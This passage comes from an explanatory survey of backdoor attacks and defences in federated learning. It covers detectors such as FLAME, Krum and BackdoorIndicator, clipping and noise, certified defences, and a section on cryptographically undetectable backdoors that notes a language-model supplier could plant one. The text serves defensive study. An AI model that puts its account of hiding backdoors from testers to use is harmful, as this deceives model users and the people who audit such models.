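Li and Dai reported that their defence consistently outperformed earlier ones. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Coward* that honest clients often scored highly too, because neural networks can be confident about pictures unlike anything they were trained on. Suppose the server has 1,000 unrelated pictures and has labelled 100 of them "bird". A client with many birds in its data returns a model that calls 900 of the 1,000 pictures birds. That model will match about 90 of the server's 100 "bird" labels, even if it has forgotten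 every label the server taught it.

Dao and colleagues tested BackdoorIndicator on CIFAR-10 with 10% of clients malicious. In the table, precision is the share of excluded updates that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious updates that the server excluded. Both cover only rounds with at least one malicious client.

| Trigger | Precision | Recall | Attack success without defence | Attack success with BackdoorIndicator |
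|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed added pattern | 10.7% | 66.6% | 58.2% | 81.6% |
| Pattern split among clients | 13.7% | 100.0% | 37.8% | 2.1% |
| Rare inputs | 13.6% | 99.2% | 46.6% | 24.4% |
| Computed pattern (A3FL) | 12.9% | 93.5% | 96.9% | 17.2% |
| Computed pattern (IBA) | 13.5% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The high recall is misleading. With ten clients per round, about 15% of the updates in these rounds were malicious, so excluding every update would have given 15% precision and 100% recall, and BackdoorIndicator did no better. Against the fixed pattern it made matters worse, probably because it removed most honest updates while letting through a third of the malicious ones.

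In rounds without malicious clients, the defence wrongly flagged 99.1% of updates. A model trained with it and no attack reached 61.3% accuracy, at least 9 percentage points lower than with any of the other five detectors. Results were somewhat better on the FEMNIST handwriting data, where precision was 20% to 30%, compared with about 10% expected from random exclusion, but the server missed more than half of the malicious updates.

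These results contradict the original claims, though an error in the benchmark's code or an unsuitable threshold could explain part of the difference. Dao and colleagues say they tried to follow each defence's original settings, but they list implementation errors among their benchmark's possible limitations. The Coward paper proposes a rival method, so its authors have a reason to stress BackdoorIndicator's faults. Still, two groups independently found that BackdoorIndicator has a very high rate of false alarms.

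In Coward, the server plants a small backdoor of its own in the global model. Honest training tends to leave it intact, while a different backdoor added later tends to erase it. A high score on the planted task therefore counts in a client's favour rather than against it, so misplaced confidence about unfamiliar pictures does less harm. Li and colleagues report significantly fewer misjudgements, but they too were testing their own method.

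### Backdoors that look like natural features

Better engineering might fix some failures of these tests. A more basic obstacle, according to Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), is that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature without assumptions about the structure of the data.

Suppose a client has 50 pictures with a small yellow square in the corner, all labelled "bird". An attacker may have added the squares and changed the labels, or the pictures may come from a bird archive that stamps its photographs with a yellow square. If the examples are identical in both cases, no calculation on them can reveal which happened. A person could check whether the pictures show birds, but this requires outside knowledge of the correct labels.

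The argument also applies to federated data poisoning. A client that runs the normal training program on the same examples will produce the same update in both cases, apart from random variation, so any test of the update, or of a global model that includes it, gives the same result. The server is at a further disadvantage because it can't look at the pictures.

Detection is still possible, but every detector therefore rests on an assumption. Neural Cleanse assumes a small pattern, and BaFFLe assumes that an attack changes the errors on ordinary inputs. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and they prove a guarantee for their detection algorithm under that assumption. The algorithm needs the training examples, so a hospital could use it to check a supplier's data before joining a federation, but a federated server could not run it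 on its clients' data.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a dishonest outside company paid to train a classifier could add a backdoor that the customer has no practical way of finding by testing.

One way to build a backdoored classifier uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone can check it with a public key, but forging one without the secret key would take an impractical amount of computation. The backdoored classifier treats part of its input as a message and another part as a signature. It changes its output if the signature is valid and otherwise behaves exactly like the classifier without the backdoor.

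To find even one input on which the two classifiers differ, a tester would have to forge a signature, so larger validation sets and cleverer searches don't help as long as the signature scheme is secure. The signature also depends on the input, so there is no common pattern for a method like Neural Cleanse to recover.

This guarantee covers only testers who submit inputs and read the answers. Someone who can inspect the parameters might notice the part that checks signatures. For certain models built from randomly chosen features, the paper gives a second construction that hides the backdoor even from someone with the full model and its training data. The dishonest trainer secretly draws the random features from a slightly different distribution. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

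Both constructions give the attacker more control than a federated client normally has. The server chooses the network's structure and starting values, so a client can't simply add a signature checker or pick the random features. Model replacement lets a client set nearly all the parameters for one round, but the theorems don't show that an ordinary image or language network can contain such a mechanism, or that the mechanism would survive averaging and further training by honest clients.

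The result applies more directly to whoever supplies the initial model. If the supplier of a large language model planted an undetectable backdoor, the backdoor would be present before any client sent an update.

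## Can the clients' updates give a backdoor away?

A server that receives individual updates can compare them with one another to look for a backdoor before it reaches the global model. The server doesn't need triggered images or a guess about the trigger. The comparison works only if malicious updates differ from honest ones more than honest updates differ among themselves, which is often not the case with non-IID data.

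### Signs of a backdoored update

A backdoored update may be unusually large. In model replacement, the malicious client multiplies its update by up to 100, so the update's length alone makes it stand out.

Malicious updates may also be unusually similar to one another. Clients that one attacker controls all train on the same hidden task, while honest clients with different data pull the model in different directions. FoolsGold, a defence from 2018, uses this pattern. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the server adds up each client's updates over many rounds, compares the totals, and gives less weight to clients whose totals are similar.

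The difference may also be concentrated in a few parameters, in which case the update's length and overall direction can look normal. In the earlier model with two inputs, for example, the backdoor changed only the weight for the sticker.

Honest clients can show all of these signs too. Suppose a model has three parameters, which matter for trucks, birds and a sticker respectively, and the server receives these updates:

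| Client | Update | Length | Angle to a typical update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical honest client | (0.4, 0.3, 0) | 0.50 | 0° |
| Honest client with only birds | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 53° |
| Malicious client | (0.4, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.54 | 22° |

A server that rejects the update with the most unusual direction would exclude the bird photographer and keep the backdoor. Checking each parameter separately would show the 0.2 in the last position, which no other client has. But it would also show that the bird photographer is the only client with a zero in the first position.

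Similarity between updates can also mislead the server, because honest clients with similar data look like colluding attackers. When Dao and colleagues trained a model with FoolsGold and no attacker, its accuracy was 10.2%, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging.

### Clipping and noise

Norm clipping, introduced earlier as norm bounding, targets size alone. It shortens any update longer than a limit $M$ by replacing each update $\Delta_k$ with

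$$\frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\;\lVert\Delta_k\rVert/M)} .$$

A server could instead discard updates longer than $M$. Sun and colleagues point out that the two rules are equivalent against an attacker who knows the limit, since that attacker would never exceed it.

"Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?" tested clipping on the attack described earlier, which makes the model read 7s by chosen writers as 1s. Each round had 30 clients, one of them malicious. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. Clipping updates to a maximum length of 3 stopped the attack and had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, but a maximum of 5 did not stop it.

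With equal weights, a limit of 3 lets one client move the global model by at most 3/30 = 0.1 per round. A limit of 5 allows 0.17. The margin between success and failure was therefore fairly narrow, and Sun and colleagues give no method for choosing the limit. They could see which limit worked because they had planted the backdoor themselves. Biswas and colleagues criticise another clipping defence, designed for learning without a server, because it depends heavily on well-chosen limits and its designers give no method for choosing them.

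Sun and colleagues then kept the limit of 5 and added a small random number to every parameter, which reduced the attack's success further without hurting ordinary accuracy much. They give the noise level as 0.025, but call it a variance in the text and a standard deviation in the graph. The technique comes from differential privacy, which uses clipping and noise to hide any one person's contribution. They call their version "weak" differential privacy because it uses much less noise than privacy normally requires, and it provides no meaningful privacy guarantee.

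Noise disrupts both the ordinary task and the backdoor. The damage to the backdoor probably lasts longer because dozens of honest clients repair the ordinary task in each round, while only malicious clients repair the backdoor.

The attack also did much worse, even without a defence, when an attacker took part in every tenth round instead of every round (equivalent to 0.33% of clients being malicious instead of 3.3%). But this experiment was relatively favourable to the defender, because honest clients also held correctly labelled 7s in the chosen writers' handwriting, which counteract the backdoor.

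### Why small shifts are enough

Clipping and the median both helped against availability attacks. These attacks have to outweigh the honest clients' updates, which push the model strongly in the right direction, so a rule that keeps the combined update close to the honest average defeats them. A backdoor, however, may need only a small push in a direction that the honest clients' updates don't affect.

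In the earlier availability example with seven clients, the malicious client lowered the median from +0.35 to +0.30, which only slowed training a little.

If a parameter matters only for the trigger, honest training doesn't push it in a consistent direction, so honest clients' updates to it are small and random, for example −0.03, −0.02, −0.01, +0.01, +0.02 and +0.03. Their median is 0. A malicious client that sends any value above +0.01 raises the median to +0.01. If this happens in 100 rounds, the parameter rises by 1.0, even though each shift is a fifth the size of the harmless one in the availability attack.

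The median worked as designed in both cases. In describing one availability attack, Zhang and colleagues note that most such rules guarantee only that the combined update stays within some distance of the correct average. If the rule allows an error of up to $e$ per round and the backdoor needs a total change of $\delta$, about $\delta/e$ rounds can be enough, provided that nothing reverses the change in between.

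Dao and colleagues tested rules of this kind against two versions of a backdoor with an added pattern on CIFAR-10. In one version, each malicious client took part once and enlarged its update. In the other, malicious clients sent ordinary-sized updates whenever the server selected them during a 300-round period. The table shows the average attack success rate when the attack ended.

| Server's rule | Single enlarged updates | Repeated ordinary-sized updates |
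|---|---|---|
| Average | 99.4% | 58.2% |
| Norm clipping | 0.0% | 48.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 82.6% |
| Median | 49.8% | 59.5% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% |

Clipping removed the backdoor in the first test but barely weakened it in the second. With repeated updates, the trimmed mean did worse than plain averaging, perhaps because it also discarded the honest updates that would have corrected the model most strongly.

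Krum had the opposite result. It compares whole updates, so small differences add up. If a malicious update differs from the others by 0.01 in each of 10,000 parameters, the total distance is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, although the difference in any single parameter could be due to chance. According to Dao and colleagues, Krum failed against enlarged updates because the malicious updates were close to one another, which led it to select one of them. On the FEMNIST handwriting data, Krum stopped the enlarged updates, but a backdoor for rare inputs still reached 96.5%.

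### FLAME

FLAME (2022) combines several of these ideas. Zhang and colleagues describe its steps:

1. The server measures the angle between every pair of updates and groups updates that point in similar directions.
2. It treats the majority group as honest and rejects the rest.
3. It clips the remaining updates to the median length, so the limit adjusts itself from round to round.
4. It averages them and adds random noise in proportion to that median length.

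In the example with three parameters, step 2 would probably reject the bird photographer and keep the malicious client. The later steps limit the harm from this mistake. A backdoored update that passes the grouping can't be longer than a typical update, and the noise may remove a weak backdoor. FLAME is designed to estimate the smallest amount of noise that removes a backdoor, because more noise would reduce accuracy.

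Independent tests of FLAME gave sharply different results. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, FLPoison, the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 17.9% under FLAME and 57.9% under plain averaging. Clean accuracy was also higher under FLAME, at 67.8% compared with 64.2%. But Dao and colleagues found that an added-pattern backdoor succeeded more often under FLAME (84.2%) than under plain averaging (58.2%).

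The detection figures explain the second result. In rounds with at least one malicious client, about 15% of the updates were malicious. FLAME rejected only 11.5% of these malicious updates, and they made up only 4.1% of all the updates it rejected. These figures imply that FLAME also rejected nearly half of the honest updates, which helped the attacker by raising the malicious share of the remaining updates to about 23%.

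Both benchmarks trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10, made clients' data differ to a similar degree in their non-IID tests, and poisoned about a third of each malicious training batch. But in FLPoison every client took part in every round, while Dao and colleagues' server received only ten updates per round, which leaves few to group. Their attack also started after the model had converged, when honest updates mostly reflect differences between clients. And the FLPoison figure averages several attacks, some of them weak. It isn't clear how much each difference contributed.

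With no attacker present, FLAME still rejected 39.3% of updates. The model reached 72.6% accuracy, close to the 74.1% reached with the best detector in the same test. But average accuracy can hide harm caused by a defence as well as by an attack. If the server rejects updates from the same unusual clients in every round, the model may perform badly for them while average accuracy hardly changes.

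### Inspecting directions more closely

Later defences look for differences that don't show up in the angle between whole updates. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) combines two measurements. The first is how well an update aligns with the overall direction of training. The second is the share of the update's most significant parameters whose signs match the majority's. If the majority signs for five such parameters are + + − + −, an update with + + − − + matches three of them, or 60%.

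The server rejects updates whose alignment is unusually low or unusually high. Very high alignment is suspicious because honest clients, each with their own data, rarely match the majority so closely. Xu and colleagues report that this defence is more robust than earlier ones on both IID and non-IID data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FAROS*, build on a 2025 defence called Scope, which exaggerates the largest parts of an update before grouping. After putting the parameters on a common scale, the server replaces each value $g$ with

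$$|g|^{\varphi}\cdot\operatorname{sign}(g).$$

With $\varphi=3$, a value of 0.9 becomes 0.729 and a value of 0.3 becomes 0.027. The ratio between them grows from 3 to 27, so a backdoor concentrated in a few parameters dominates the comparison.

Honest clients with unusual data also have a few large values, and Scope's fixed exponent exaggerates those too. Hu and colleagues therefore set the exponent anew in each round:

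$$\varphi_t = 1+(\varphi_{\max}-1)\,e^{-kD_t},$$

where $D_t$ measures how widely the updates' directions are spread and $k$ sets how quickly the exponent falls. When the updates are similar, $\varphi_t$ is close to its maximum and the server looks hard for small differences. When they are spread out, $\varphi_t$ approaches 1 and the server exaggerates less.

Hu and colleagues interpret a small spread as a sign of a well-hidden attack. But updates are also similar when every client is honest and the data are nearly IID, and a high exponent would then exaggerate harmless differences. FAROS also starts its grouping from a core of several clients that closely resemble one another, because Scope's single starting update could be a bad choice. It still assumes that most clients in each round are honest. Hu and colleagues report that it beats existing defences on both attack success and accuracy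 in their own tests.

### The same defences against both kinds of attack

In FLPoison, Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on two datasets, with two training algorithms and both IID and non-IID data, for a total of 2,040 combinations. The table gives averages on CIFAR-10. The model poisoning attacks are untargeted, and the data poisoning attacks are targeted.

| Server's rule | Accuracy under untargeted attacks | Accuracy under targeted attacks | Attack success rate |
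|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 57.2% | 64.2% | 57.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 61.8% | 69.8% | 62.2% |
| Norm clipping | 65.4% | 70.8% | 54.5% |
| Median | 68.8% | 73.7% | 54.5% |
| FLTrust | 72.0% | 71.3% | 46.3% |
| DnC | 69.8% | 69.5% | 17.6% |
| FLAME | 67.4% | 67.8% | 17.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 64.6% | 68.0% | 8.6% |

The median raised accuracy under untargeted attacks by almost 12 percentage points but lowered the targeted attacks' success rate by only 3 points. Multi-Krum was less effective than the median against untargeted attacks but far more effective against targeted ones. Someone who chose a defence by its accuracy under untargeted attacks would pick FLTrust, under which targeted attacks still succeeded 46% of the time.

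FLTrust requires the server to have a small clean dataset. The server trains on it, weights each client's update by how well its direction agrees with that of the server's update, and ignores any that point the opposite way. This protects well against updates that reverse training, but a backdoored update that also improves the ordinary task can agree quite well with the server's.

DnC did well against both kinds of attack. It finds the direction in which the clients' updates vary most and removes the updates that lie furthest along it. This method is well suited to attacks in which several clients push the model in the same direction, whatever their goal.

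Results vary a good deal within these averages. The targeted group includes label flipping, which succeeded only 9% of the time on average across the defences, and a backdoor attack that succeeded 5% of the time. Both lower every figure in the last column. On the MNIST digits, the median was more useful, reducing the average success rate from 76.7% to 42.4%. Multi-Krum's average there was 32.5% instead of 8.6%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is almost no robust defence against either kind of attack when the data are non-IID.

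They also varied the share of malicious clients on MNIST from 10% to 48%. Averaged over several defences, accuracy fell by 35 points under sign flipping. Under the backdoor attacks, accuracy hardly changed, while the attacks' success rates rose by 4 to 37 points.

### How far to trust published results

A defence's published results depend on the attacks its designers tried. Attackers who know which check a server uses have sometimes got past it.

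Even without such an attacker, results often fail to carry over to new conditions. Dao and colleagues tested DeepSight, a defence that infers from each update what sort of data the client trained on. Against an added-pattern backdoor, it caught 93.7% of malicious updates on FEMNIST but 10.4% on CIFAR-10. Multi-Krum was the best detector on CIFAR-10, where 83% of the updates it rejected were malicious, compared with 26% on FEMNIST. Dao and colleagues also gave Multi-Krum the exact number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server wouldn't know. With that number, Multi-Krum can't raise false alarms in rounds without an attacker.

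A low attack success rate can also come from a model that hardly works. One defence reverses the update to any parameter when too few clients agree on its direction. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the success rate of attacks using repeated updates from 58.2% to 11.3%, but in a test without attackers its model reached only 27.9% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging. Clients with different data disagree about many parameters, so the defence probably reversed much of what honest clients had learned.

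Published attacks can also be weaker than they first appear. In one well-known attack, each malicious client plants only part of the trigger pattern. Its inventors assumed that the server would select all the malicious clients in the same round. When Dao and colleagues selected clients at random, the attack reached only 37.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.2% for an ordinary pattern, and 0.2% on FEMNIST. Two methods for making backdoors last longer worked much better when all the malicious clients held the same data. If a defence stops one of these attacks under realistic conditions, the attack may already have been weak.

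Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, looked for such problems in 50 papers from leading venues.

| How the papers tested their defences | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Used only the MNIST digits | About 30% |
| Used IID client data | About 50% |
| Used a slow training algorithm that averages after every step | About 40% |
| Used only simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels | About 40% |
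| Tested a cross-device system | 24% |
| Reported results for individual clients | 4% |

Most of these choices favour the defence. On IID data, honest updates are similar, so a malicious one is easier to spot. Simple attacks are easier to stop than ones designed to evade the defence. The slow algorithm instead favours the attacker by giving it more rounds to do damage, so a defence may appear to fail for reasons unrelated to its design. Small systems favour defences that judge clients by their history, which a server can't do if most phones take part only once or twice.

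The last row matters most for targeted attacks, because overall accuracy can hide both damage to the attacked group and the exclusion of honest clients with unusual data. Khan and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy for each class and each client.

The survey's own experiments use only untargeted attacks, on the grounds that these are stronger because they affect all inputs, so they don't measure how much each flaw exaggerates protection against backdoors. For instance, the survey criticises MNIST because models trained on it resist attacks even without a defence. Yet in FLPoison, targeted attacks under plain averaging succeeded more often on MNIST (76.7%) than on CIFAR-10 (57.9%). MNIST is still a poor stand-in for real federated data, but it isn't always an easy case for a backdoor defence.

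### Certified limits

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee that holds against every attack below a certain strength, known or unknown. CRFL (2021) was the first such defence against backdoors in federated learning. After each round, the server scales down the global model's parameters if their norm exceeds a limit, then adds random noise. To make a prediction, the system creates many noisy copies of the finished model and returns their most common answer.

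The vote limits what an attacker can change. Let $D$ be the distance between the parameters of the model that the attack produced and those of the model that training without the attack would have produced. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise in each parameter and $p$ the share of noisy copies that vote for the winning answer. A standard result says that both models give the same answer if

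$$D<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function used earlier. With $\sigma=0.1$ and 90% of the votes, the answer is safe for any $D$ below 0.128. With 70% of the votes, the limit is 0.052. CRFL uses a related argument and derives a bound on $D$ by tracking how close the two models must stay from round to round.

A stronger guarantee needs more noise, and noisier copies make more mistakes. In FLPoison, CRFL's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 under targeted attacks was 53.9%, about 10 points below plain averaging. The attacks succeeded 63.4% of the time, slightly more than under plain averaging. On MNIST, CRFL lowered accuracy by only about a point, but attack success was practically unchanged at 76%. These results don't contradict the theorem, because the attacks were presumably stronger than the certified limit and so the guarantee didn't cover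 them.

Ensemble methods give a guarantee without adding noise. The server trains many global models, each on a different small subset of clients, and the models vote on every input. Suppose there are 100 clients, two of them malicious, and each model uses ten. Then 81% of subsets contain no malicious client, so the attacker can influence at most 19% of the votes. Switching a vote from the leading answer to the runner-up narrows the lead by two votes, so a lead of more than 38 percentage points is safe. With ten malicious clients, only 33% of subsets contain none of them, and no lead is large enough to be safe.

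The drawback is that each model learns from only ten clients, which lowers its accuracy. The server also has to train many models instead of one. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten clients out of 100, so in practice the server would train models for only a sample of these groups, and the guarantee would hold only with high probability.

### Detection under secure aggregation

Most of these defences work only if the server can see each update, which secure aggregation prevents. The server can ask clients to clip their own updates, but a malicious client can ignore the request.

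Defences that act on the global model still work, because they don't require access to individual updates. The server can add noise to the sum, and CRFL clips the norm of the combined model's parameters. But without a limit on the size of each client's update, one enlarged update can dominate a round.

Cryptography can enforce such a limit. In a range proof, a client proves that each number in its update lies within an allowed range without revealing the numbers. Sun and colleagues suggested combining these proofs with secure aggregation, but noted in 2019 that doing so efficiently was still an open problem. Limiting each parameter separately is weaker than limiting the length of the whole update. In a model with 199,210 parameters, a client that may change each by 0.01 can send an update with a length of 4.5.

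Such proofs give up very little privacy, because they reveal to the server only that the update obeys the rule. But they protect only as well as clipping does, and clipping failed against repeated small updates in Dao and colleagues' tests. Comparing the directions of several clients' hidden updates would require a much more complicated proof.

As with availability attacks, the server can learn more by comparing the summed updates of small groups of clients. Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *FL-PBM*, describe one such system, SAFELearning, which assigns clients to groups at random and reveals part of the parameters. They say its drawback is the extra computation.

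Smaller groups make malicious updates easier to detect but give each client less privacy. Suppose honest updates vary along some direction with a standard deviation of $s$, and a malicious one is off by $4s$. Viewed individually, the malicious update is an obvious outlier. In a sum of 16 updates, honest variation grows to $4s$, so the malicious update shifts the sum by just one standard deviation, which often happens by chance. In a group of four, the shift would be two standard deviations, but each client's update would be hidden among only three others. If the server rejects a group of 16 to exclude one attacker, it also loses 15 honest updates.

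Testing only the global model, as BaFFLe does, preserves all the privacy that secure aggregation provides. But the server can't tell which client is malicious, and it can miss a backdoor that doesn't change the model's errors on ordinary inputs.

Another option is to check the data before training. Wehbi and colleagues propose a program that runs inside protected hardware on each client, where the client's owner can't alter it. It groups the client's pictures by their main visual features, removes the most suspicious ones and blurs the moderately suspicious ones to disrupt any trigger. They report that this lowered attack success by up to 95% compared with plain averaging, with clean accuracy above 90% in most experiments. The server never needs to see an update. But every client needs suitable hardware, and because the program acts only on the data, it offers no protection if an attacker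 can alter the update after training. Unusual pictures from honest clients may also look suspicious, just as unusual updates do.

Protected hardware on the server could ease the conflict more directly. A program there could compare individual contributions and release only the combined result, as Gboard's new system already does for training. The operator would have to trust the program's assessments without seeing the updates, and the clients' privacy would depend on the hardware instead of on cryptography alone.
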